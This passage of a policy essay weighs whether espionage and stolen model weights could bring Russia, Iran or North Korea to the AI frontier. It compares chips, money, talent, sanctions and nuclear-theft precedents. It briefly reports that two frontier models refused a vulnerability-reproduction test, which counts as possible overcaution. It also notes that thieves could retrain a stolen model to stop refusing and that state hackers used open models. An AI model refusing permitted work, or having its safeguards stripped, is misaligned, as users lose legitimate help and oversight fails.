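Other budget totals for Iran disagree, and the exchange rate makes them harder to compare. Recorded Future cites a budget of 50 trillion rials for the year to March 2025, which an Iranian newspaper converted to about $100 million, implying a rate of 500,000 rials to the dollar. On the open market, a dollar cost about 850,000 rials in early February 2025, which would make the budget worth only about $59 million. The difference matters because an Iranian buyer cannot get smuggled chips at the official rate.

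Chips also cost more in Iran. Mironenko puts the price of an advanced GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, and The National reports that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price. At three times the midpoint, or $105,000 each, the whole $115.6 million would buy about 1,100 GPUs, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. That many H100s would take about five months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, so Iran could perhaps afford one serious attempt at training such a model.

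| Spender | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compute, 2026 commitment | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure, yearly rate in July–September 2026 | $40 billion |
| Sber | All AI investment, 2026 plan | $4.2 billion |
| Z.ai | Research compute, year to June 2025 | $216 million |
| MiniMax | Research compute, year to September 2025 | $141 million |
| Iran's development fund | AI grants and loans, January 2025 | $116 million |

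### What stolen cryptocurrency has not bought

North Korea is a useful test of how much a lack of money explains the lag in AI. By TRM Labs' count, the country stole about $5.4 billion in cryptocurrency from 2017 to 2025. Even if launderers and frozen accounts took half, the remaining $2.7 billion would have paid for MiniMax's year of research compute 19 times over. These figures exclude this year's thefts, because most of that money came from the Binance theft in late October, too recently to have paid for a model.

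No North Korean model has appeared, so money cannot be the only thing missing. Sanctions are part of the reason, because no legal supplier will sell the country a computing cluster, and a smuggler has to turn stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money before paying most sellers. North Korea also cannot rent chips openly or hire people who have already trained models, as MiniMax could.

North Korea's priorities are another part of the explanation. A UN panel reported in 2024 that, according to one government, cyber operations paid for about 40% of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. If Kim wants missiles first, the stolen money was never available for a language model, so the country's lack of one is weaker evidence of what that money could have bought.

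Whether North Korea lacks the will or the means to build an AI cluster may depend on the cluster's size. The country regularly smuggles in missile parts, fuel and luxury cars, so it could probably get a thousand AI chips if Kim made them a priority. If it has no cluster of that size, a good explanation is that he has other priorities. North Korea could not build a cluster of 50,000 chips even if Kim put AI first.

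### Milk without the cow

At a panel Sber held during the 2016 St Petersburg economic forum, Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, said that Russia had often invented new technologies but always failed to turn them into businesses. He summed up its policy as "You want the milk without the cow." The economist Aleksei Kiselev, who helped to organise the panel, recounts this in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026).

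One of Graham's examples dates from the 1870s, when the Russian engineer Pavel Yablochkov lit streets in Paris with electric lamps, but foreign companies came to dominate electric lighting. In another, two Soviet physicists shared the 1964 Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, but Russia never became a leading laser manufacturer. Graham blamed weak property rights, the absence of political competition and courts that were not independent, and Kiselev thinks little has changed.

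Weak property rights discourage investment most when a project is slow and expensive. Suppose a company will be worth $1 billion in ten years if it succeeds, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone powerful takes it from its owners. The chance that they still own it after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the risk removes about 40% of the expected reward. The owners of a shop that recovers its costs in two years face the same yearly risk, but they have about a 90% chance of keeping it that long. OpenAI, which was still losing money ten years after its founding, is an extreme example of a slow and expensive project.

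Kiselev's best evidence is Nebius, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh built it from the parts of Yandex outside Russia. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian operations in 2024 for about $5.4 billion, under Russian rules that capped the price at half the market value for departing foreign owners. The parent kept about 1,300 staff and renamed itself Nebius. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy computing power from Nebius in a deal worth $17.4 billion, more than three times the sale price of the Russian business.

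Kiselev argues that no company in Russia could have won this contract, because of sanctions and because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its data. That seems right, but it makes Nebius weak evidence about property rights in particular. When Volozh's engineers moved to the Netherlands, they gained better courts, legal access to Nvidia's chips and American customers all at once. Nebius also sells computing power rather than a frontier model of its own.

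Russia does have successful technology companies, as Kiselev acknowledges, including the online retailers Ozon and Wildberries. But Wildberries also illustrates the risk, as two people died in a shooting at its Moscow office in September 2024 during a dispute over control of the company.

Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s. Western sanctions kept foreign competitors out, and local versions of Amazon and Uber grew quickly. Kiselev writes that members of the elite then took these businesses, and that many entrepreneurs gave up because they could not defend their rights in court. Kiselev names no companies, so readers cannot check how common such seizures were. Iran's rankings in the 2024 Global Innovation Index, cited by Recorded Future, offer some indirect support. The country came 64th overall, but 127th for institutions and 131st for regulation.

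Recorded Future also describes bureaucratic confusion. A council set up to protect the values of the Islamic Revolution reviewed 18,000 documents before approving Iran's National AI Organization, partly to keep out Western influence. The organisation opened in July 2024, but by March 2025 an Iranian news agency was suggesting that the government might dissolve it, so private investors would have had trouble telling who was in charge.

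### The Chinese exception

China is a serious problem for Kiselev's argument that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power "are destined for technological stagnation". Chinese developers have built the world's best open models, and Kiselev's own essay names DeepSeek beside ChatGPT as a product that is transforming the world economy. Yet the Communist Party controls China's courts, and in November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public.

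A weaker version of the argument fits China better. Investors may not need independent courts if they believe the government wants private technology companies to succeed and will usually let them keep their profits. Chinese investors seem to believe this, since MiniMax and Z.ai both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Kiselev's own figures are consistent with this. In 2020, listed companies were worth 45% of GDP in Russia, 80% in China and 195% in the United States. Share prices also depend on interest rates and the mix of industries, so these figures are only a rough guide to trust.

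Competition may matter more than courts. At least half a dozen Chinese companies train large models, so when one chooses a bad method, others can overtake it. In Russia, five companies took 95% of AI revenue in 2024, according to an estimate reported by bne IntelliNews. Only Sber is known to train very large models from scratch, so if its engineers pick the wrong design, Russia has no domestic rival to fall back on.

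Censorship is a poor explanation for the same reason. One complaint in Mironenko's article is that Sber's filter was so strict that it made GigaChat unusable. A filter like that drives away customers, but Chinese developers also have to keep their models away from forbidden political subjects, and those models still write excellent code.

A state could also ignore Graham's problem and fund a model without private investors, as the Soviet Union funded its rockets. GigaChat is partly such a project, because the state controls Sber. This method works up to a point, but no government has yet spent $40 billion a year on a model that brings in no revenue. Anthropic can spend that much because customers and investors pay for it.

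### The cost of the war

Russia planned to spend about 13.5 trillion roubles on defence in 2025, or 6.3% of its GDP. The estimated cost of developing GigaChat 4 equals about four hours of that spending, so Russia can still afford a model like that despite the war. Matching Anthropic's compute bill would cost about 3.3 trillion roubles a year, a quarter of the defence budget. That would be a very large sum for Russia even in peacetime, and the government is already short of money.

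The Russian government has turned to technology companies for some of the money it needs. In January 2026 it raised value-added tax from 20% to 22% and increased the main social insurance rate for IT companies from 7.6% to 15%. The insurance increase partly reversed the help the government had given these companies to keep their staff. Kiselev adds that Russians now face petrol shortages and that energy companies are paying for their own air defences.

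The war also takes workers. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said that about 450,000 people signed contracts with the army in 2024, when unemployment was already below 3%. Few can have been AI researchers, but data centres need electricians and builders, and the army's very high pay makes them more expensive to hire. The Labour Ministry expects Russia to be short of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030.

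### How the shortages feed one another

A researcher with few chips runs fewer experiments and learns more slowly than one at OpenAI. That is a reason to leave even if the pay at home is good, and it may be what Mironenko's source meant by professional satisfaction. When enough experienced people leave a company, investors have less reason to believe it can train a good model, so it raises less money and buys fewer chips. Sanctions can start this cycle by cutting off chips, and in Russia the war also started it by driving people out.

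Iran's weak point is a lack of customers. Companies there buy little AI, so graduates leave, and The National reports that research rarely reaches the market. With few products on sale, companies have little reason to start buying.

Stolen weights would do little to break the cycle. They could give the remaining engineers a better tool, but they would not bring back those who now work at OpenAI, and a company could not easily raise money by selling access to a stolen model.

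Some things work against the cycle. When half of a team leaves, each remaining member has twice as many chips. A state-controlled bank can keep funding work when private investors would stop, and weak teams can build on strong Chinese models that are free to use. GigaChat 4 is much better than the model Sber released in July, so Russian AI is clearly not collapsing.

It is harder to tell whether Russia is still losing ground. In September 2025 industry leaders told *Kommersant* that the country was about six months behind its global competitors, according to bne IntelliNews. A year later, Gref estimated that it was six months behind China and about a year behind the United States. If both estimates were accurate, the gap with the leaders doubled in a year, as a strong cycle would predict. But Russian executives may instead have become franker about the gap, in which case the shortages could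 be keeping Russia at a roughly constant distance, like the country that only imitates in Aghion and Jaravel's model.

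## Rival explanations and what three cases can show

Russia, Iran and North Korea are short of chips, experienced engineers, investors and customers, but that alone does not prove that the shortages keep them from the frontier. Their intelligence services may never have seriously tried to steal frontier AI, or they may have stolen it and kept quiet. Sanctions and war may also have caused all the shortages at once, which would make it hard to tell which shortage matters.

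### They may never have tried

An intelligence service has a limited number of good hackers, so it has to choose its targets, and nobody has shown that any of the three countries ever targeted a frontier model's weights. If they never did, their lack of a frontier model can't be used to judge how much stolen weights would help.

North Korea fits this explanation best. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* describes speeches and newspaper articles in which officials present AI as a way to develop the country and strengthen the state, and show little interest in consumer products. State newspapers print what the leadership wants people to read, so they are weak evidence of secret plans. But the regime can automate a factory or recognise faces in a crowd without a frontier model, and its best hackers already do very profitable work stealing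 from cryptocurrency exchanges.

Free models also weaken the motive to steal closed ones, and for some purposes they are more useful than the best closed models. The French developer Mistral reported in October 2026 that its new model, Mistral Large 4, scored 82% on a test in which a model reproduces a real software flaw and then repairs it. That was the highest score of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused to do the task. Mistral promised to publish the weights by the end of that month. A thief could retrain a stolen Claude to stop refusing, but a hacker has less reason to steal one if he can download a model that already does the task.

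At least Russia and Iran also appear to want advanced AI badly. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Buyers in both countries pay high prices for smuggled chips, and their suppliers risk prison. A government that goes to this much trouble for hardware would probably accept a leading company's model weights if its spies could get them, but this does not show that it ordered them to try.

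The three countries may not have tried to steal frontier AI technology, but American companies reached the frontier without theft. Sber is openly trying to build the best model it can, with state backing and billions of dollars, and it is still about a year behind. A lack of effort by Russian spies cannot explain why Russian engineers lag, so the other shortages must be part of the reason. This argument is weaker for Iran and does not work for North Korea, where nobody is known to have attempted a large model.

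This explanation most weakens claims about what a successful theft would achieve. Published weights give a fair idea of what these countries could do with stolen ones, since downloading a free model is much like stealing one four months later. There is no such substitute for a leading company's private training code and experiment records. Sber has made good use of DeepSeek's published methods, so it might make good use of Anthropic's secret ones, but nobody has observed it trying.

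### They may have succeeded in secret

Russia, Iran or North Korea could plausibly have stolen frontier model weights without being detected, since the leading companies cannot reliably keep out government hackers and copying a file leaves the original in place. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, cites interviews with employees of American AI developers, some of whom reportedly believe that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. They joke that their own company is the leading Chinese AI lab, because China is probably spying on everything it does. These are employees' suspicions, reported at third hand and mostly about China. But if China can steal a company's weights unnoticed, Russia's SVR presumably could too.

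North Korea has also hidden things bigger than a file, including a uranium enrichment plant at its Yongbyon nuclear site. In November 2010 it showed the plant to the American physicist Siegfried Hecker, whose hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Outsiders had suspected an enrichment programme, but no one had publicly identified the plant despite years of satellite surveillance of the site.

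The signs of a stolen model depend on how the thief uses it. An intelligence service that runs the stolen weights on a few servers would leave very few signs, though its hackers might suddenly start using many previously unknown software flaws or stop using weaker models. A company that trained its own model on the stolen model's answers might give itself away. Mahmood gives the example of DeepSeek, whose V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT.

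The little evidence available suggests there is no hidden model. Hackers linked to the GRU were sending requests to a Qwen model on an American website in 2025, and North Korea's Kimsuky group was setting up free models in 2026. Neither would be an obvious choice for a service that had a much better model. But intelligence agencies keep secrets from their own staff, so another unit could have a model that these hackers don't know about.

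A state that was secretly *keeping up* with the frontier would be far easier to spot. Centrifuges use little electricity, which helps explain how North Korea hid so many, whereas a cluster of 50,000 H100s would draw roughly 70 to 100 megawatts. The state would also have to put its best researchers on the project. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. If Russia had a secret AI project on that scale, Sber's best researchers would probably have stopped publishing too, but they still release models and explain how they built them.

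How much the lack of evidence should count depends on how likely outsiders were to notice. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the evidence, that a state has a secret programme, and *d* the chance that outsiders would have found out by now. If nobody has, the chance falls to:

p × (1 − d) ÷ (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose *p* is 20% in both cases. If outsiders would discover quiet use of stolen weights only a quarter of the time, finding no sign of it lowers the chance that it is happening only from 20% to about 16%. If they would discover a programme that keeps up with the frontier 95% of the time, finding no sign of one lowers the chance that it exists to about 1%. These inputs are guesses, but with any reasonable inputs, a hidden rival to Anthropic is less likely than a hidden copy of Claude.

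Russia could still be using a stolen model in secret, and people worried about Russian hacking have reason to take that possibility seriously. But the stolen copy would not keep Russia at the frontier for long, because it would soon be out of date.

### Sanctions and war as a common cause

The United States has restricted trade with Iran for most of the time since 1979. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, and Western governments have sanctioned Russia since 2014, much more heavily since 2022. Sanctions block chips, scare off investors, cut companies off from foreign customers and give researchers a reason to leave. All three countries therefore have several shortages at once, and comparing them cannot show which of these shortages caused the lag in AI.

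This explanation partly overlaps with the one it is meant to rival, because sanctions do much of their damage by causing the shortages. The two differ on what would happen if the sanctions ended. If Russia lacks only chips, it could buy them and might catch up within a year or two. It would stay behind for much longer if it also lacks engineers who have led large training runs and investors who can wait ten years for a profit.

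The three countries differ a little. Russia's Sber and North Korea both lag despite having money, and Iran lags despite publishing many AI papers. These differences show that no single input is enough, but they don't show how much each one contributes.

Russia's history is more useful because the country was clearly behind before the heaviest sanctions began. In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM, a model with 100 billion weights, trained on American chips that the company could still buy legally. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, two years earlier, and Google had announced a model with 540 billion that April. The number of weights is only a crude measure of quality. Russia's lag today, about a year, doesn't look any longer than it was then. Without sanctions it might be shorter, because Chinese developers have since made it much easier to follow the leaders by publishing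 their weights and methods.

China's progress also suggests that sanctions alone don't explain the lag. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese developers are only months behind the frontier. They do have advantages that Russian developers lack, including a huge home market and foreign customers. Most countries have no frontier model even though they are under no sanctions, so it makes sense to compare Russia with some of them.

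### Four kinds of country

Countries can be sorted by whether they are known for stealing technology on a large scale and by how strong their AI ecosystem is.

| | Strong AI ecosystem | Weak AI ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong espionage** | China: some months behind the frontier | Russia: about a year behind. Iran and North Korea: no large models of their own |
| **Not known for stealing AI** | France, South Korea and, less clearly, the United Arab Emirates: good models, but behind the best American and Chinese ones | Most other countries: no large models of their own |

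The table omits the United States because no country is ahead of it to steal from. The sorting is rough, since Sber makes Russia's ecosystem much stronger than Iran's, and France has very capable spies. According to Kao and Tadepalli, the United States passed the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 partly because it suspected France of spying on the computer industry. The bottom row means only that these countries are not widely accused of stealing AI.

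A simple equation makes it easier to see what Russia, Iran and North Korea can settle. Let *S* be 1 for a country with strong espionage and 0 for any other, and let *E* be 1 for a strong ecosystem and 0 for a weak one. Then:

closeness to the frontier = k + a × S + b × E + c × S × E

- *k* is how close a country gets with neither.
- *a* is what espionage adds by itself.
- *b* is what a strong ecosystem adds by itself.
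- *c* is the extra that espionage adds when the ecosystem is strong.

For Russia, Iran and North Korea, *E* is 0, so the terms with *b* and *c* disappear and only *k* + *a* is left. Their record shows that *k* + *a* falls well short of the frontier, which refutes the claim that espionage is sufficient. But their record puts no limit on *c*, so it is consistent with the belief that espionage greatly helps a country that already has chips, engineers and money.

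That person's claim is about *a* + *c*, and only China has both *S* and *E* equal to 1. Subtracting the bottom-left cell (*k* + *b*) from China's (*k* + *a* + *b* + *c*) isolates *a* + *c* only if the ecosystems in the two cells are equally strong, and China's is much larger than France's or South Korea's.

### France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. It revises the tests often, so scores are comparable only within the same version of the index.

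Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 is France's best model and that in October 2026 it was the best from outside the United States and China. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports that it scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index and ranked 64th of 225 models. 송's *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (2026) gives scores of 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 55 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on what appears to be nearly the same version.

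Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which took about two months. If each chip did about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run used:

3,800 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. France has good universities, legal access to chips and a company that raised €3 billion in September, but it is still far from the frontier.

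South Korea's best result came from a much smaller project. The South Korean government is paying several teams to develop models that could rival American and Chinese ones. One team, Motif Technologies, used 30 developers and about 700 government-supplied chips to build a model with 314 billion weights in about five months, according to 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입*. In August the finished model, Motif 3, scored 47 on an older version of the index, which put it tenth in the world according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. The government still dropped Motif from the programme, because the judges gave more weight to practical usefulness than to test scores. The three teams that stayed scored between 31 and 37 (서 (2026), in *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위*).

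Motif estimated that it was only three to five months behind the leaders, which is probably too generous. If Mistral's 38 was the best score outside the United States and China in October, Motif 3 could have scored at most 38 on the newer tests. Chinese models similarly lost ground later that month, when Artificial Analysis (2026) moved most of the index to private questions and answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, with 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

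The United Arab Emirates has money and a government that has treated AI as a priority for years. In 2023 one of its state institutes released Falcon 180B, then among the largest open models, after training it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. In 2025 another of its institutions released K2 Think, which it built from Alibaba's Qwen, as Yandex does with its models. Any Emirati model on the index in October 2026 must have scored below Mistral's 38. The country has few engineers who have trained frontier models, but its limited chip supply also helps explain the lag. Washington approved the sale of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to an Emirati company only in November 2025, and a large cluster takes time to produce results.

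The comparison with France weakens the case for blaming sanctions. France is not under sanctions, yet its best model scored only about six points higher than GigaChat 4 on one of the tests Sber reported. One public test is thin evidence. Still, much of the gap between Russian and American models also exists between French and American models, and sanctions cannot explain that part. The leading American companies spend far more on compute and research than anyone in France or Russia.

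Motif also makes it harder to blame compute for everything. Smugglers could bring 700 chips into Russia or Iran. The South Korean government was supplying Nvidia's B200s, which can do about 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so even five months of uninterrupted work would come to:

700 × 9 × 10¹⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ operations

This compute has to cover the experiments as well as the final run, so the final run was probably no larger than GigaChat 4's. If 30 engineers can build a model as good as Motif 3 with that much compute, a shortage of chips does not fully explain why Iran has nothing similar. Either Iran lacks the engineers or its government has not asked the right ones to build such a model. Motif's team had unusual experience, because the company grew out of Moreh, which makes software for running AI on large numbers of chips. But compute still looks decisive for closing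 the remaining gap to the frontier, which Motif has not closed either.

### Why China remains disputed

Mahmood makes the strongest case that theft keeps China close. China has about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone, split among dozens of developers and universities. Yet since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. Mahmood argues that the lag would be this regular if Chinese developers waited for each new American model, distilled it and released the result, and less regular if they did independent research. Mahmood's brief, written for the America First Policy Institute, calls for Congress to act against China, but the argument still deserves an answer.

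A steady lag has other possible causes. Developers everywhere read the same papers and learn from each American release which ideas are worth trying, even if they never query the released model. In the growth model described by Aghion and Jaravel, a country that imitates at a constant rate settles at a constant distance from the leader, whether or not the imitation is legal.

Much of the imitation is probably legal. Hannas and Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that China obtains foreign AI technology mainly in ways that break no law, and that its reputation as a copycat is overstated. They were writing years before the current distillation campaigns, so the balance may have shifted. According to Lohn, it is uncertain whether distillation violates American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage.

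China may not be trying as hard to lead as Americans assume. Lohn thinks its developers are competing mainly for wide adoption, with cheap models that are good enough for most purposes. The Chinese government blocks American chatbots, and by late April it had not let companies buy any of the advanced chips that the United States had recently agreed to sell. Some of China's lag may therefore be a choice. Lohn does not say how much of the country's progress comes from theft.

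Comparing China with other countries cannot settle how much espionage has helped its AI developers. In July the preview of Motif 3 scored 44 on the index, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three months later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17 points more than Mistral Large 4. If these gaps measured the effect of Chinese espionage, it would have added nothing in the first case and all 17 points in the second. Neither result is believable, because each pair of developers also differs in money, chips and talent. Motif may even have learned from published Chinese models that owed something to American ones.

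Chipmaking shows more clearly what theft can do for a country with a strong industry. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* describes how Chinese engineers built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. They used parts from older ASML machines and hired former ASML employees. Other former employees, at a start-up called XTAL, had earlier stolen more than two million lines of the company's software. Not all of the work was copied, as one senior scientist who left ASML for Shanghai developed a different kind of laser for the machine. The prototype is an early step, since ASML needed 15 years to get from its first prototype to reliable production. Russia has some of the same stolen documents but is nowhere near building a prototype.

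### The Soviet atomic bomb

The history of nuclear weapons is the best reason to doubt that theft is useless to a country with a weak ecosystem. The Second World War killed about 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked much of the country's industry. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

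The spying helped a great deal, but it could not replace a nuclear industry. The historian David Holloway estimates that it saved the Soviet bomb project one or two years. The CIA estimated in 1950 that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the project, most of them mining uranium. The Soviet Union also had excellent physicists, some of whom had published calculations on nuclear chain reactions before the war. The project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, used the stolen documents partly to check his colleagues' work, usually without telling them where the answers came from.

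By 1951 Soviet scientists had tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter than their copy of the American one and nearly twice as powerful. The Soviet Union had thus learned to improve on what it stole, as a country that stole frontier AI would need to do.

### A. Q. Khan's centrifuges

Unlike the Soviet Union, which was a great scientific power, Pakistan in the 1970s was a poor country with little advanced industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He took home copies of the centrifuge designs and a list of their parts suppliers. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978, could enrich it to weapons grade by the early 1980s, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

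Khan's network then sold the technology to other countries. Iran bought its first drawings and parts in 1987 and had about 19,000 centrifuges in place by 2013. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote that Khan gave North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, and North Korea later built the plant that Hecker saw. Iran and North Korea, two of the three countries that lag in AI, have therefore already turned stolen designs into a working industry.

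They had help that a hacker cannot provide. Khan had spent three years among people who built centrifuges, so he brought tacit knowledge as well as drawings, and European companies sold Pakistan many of the parts. Even with this help, Iran did not announce until 2006, 19 years after the first purchase, that it had enriched uranium to the level a power station needs.

Libya bought from the same network but had enriched no uranium when it gave up the programme in December 2003. It had oil money, designs, sample machines and drawings of a warhead, and it had ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges, but it had assembled only a few small groups of machines. It had very few engineers who could have run a plant. Libya also stopped partly because a ship carrying centrifuge parts was intercepted and because it wanted better relations with the West, so this was not a pure test of skill. Still, the same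 stolen designs produced very different results in countries with different engineers and levels of determination, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts.

### Fixed and moving targets

The Soviet Union copied an atomic bomb in four years but never caught up in chips, although it had the same spies, planners and universities for both. Arena attributes the failure in chips to difficulty using the stolen technology, since the Soviets collected it successfully. Soviet factories could not keep making transistors smaller.

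Part of the explanation is that a bomb is a fixed target. A copy of the 1945 design would still destroy a city today. Suppose a leader improves by 12 points a year and a follower, starting 24 points behind, improves by 6. After four years the follower reaches the leader's original position, which is enough if that was the goal. But it has not matched the leader, which is now 48 points ahead.

By the standard people apply to frontier AI, Iran's basic centrifuge, derived from the design Khan took, is far behind, but it can still enrich uranium for a bomb. It does around one unit of enrichment work a year, while a modern Urenco machine does perhaps 40 or more. The uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units, so 5,000 of the old machines could produce it in a year and 1,000 could do it in five. The slower route yields equally good uranium. An AI developer with few chips can also wait longer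 for a training run to finish, but the model will be out of date by then.

There is also some evidence that stolen technology is worth less in fields that move quickly. Kao and Tadepalli found that American victims of espionage lost the most revenue in industries that spend relatively little on research. Their explanation is that a few established technologies matter more in those industries, whereas in faster-moving ones a stolen technology would soon have become obsolete anyway. They measured the victims' losses rather than the thieves' gains, but the same explanation may apply to AI, which moves very quickly.

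A nuclear arsenal can also be useful while it is small. North Korea can deter the United States with a few dozen warheads, even though the United States has several thousand. An AI industry, by contrast, has to run its models every day for every customer and replace both the models and the chips every few years. Uranium exists in many countries, and a state can force prisoners to mine it, but factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and forced labour cannot replace those factories.

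Some uses of AI are more like the nuclear cases. A spy agency that wants a model good enough to hack a particular kind of power station has a fixed target, at least until the owners improve their defences. It needs only a few servers, and it can steal a finished model, whereas Khan could not steal a finished bomb. For this kind of goal, the nuclear cases are a fair warning that a weak economy does little to hold a country back.

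The difference could also shrink for frontier development. Lohn points out that companies are now writing down their engineers' experience for AI agents to use, in a form that is easy to steal. Khan had to spend three years in the Netherlands to learn what the drawings left out. A hacker who copied an AI company's instructions to its own agents might get much of the equivalent knowledge in an afternoon, but would not get the chips.
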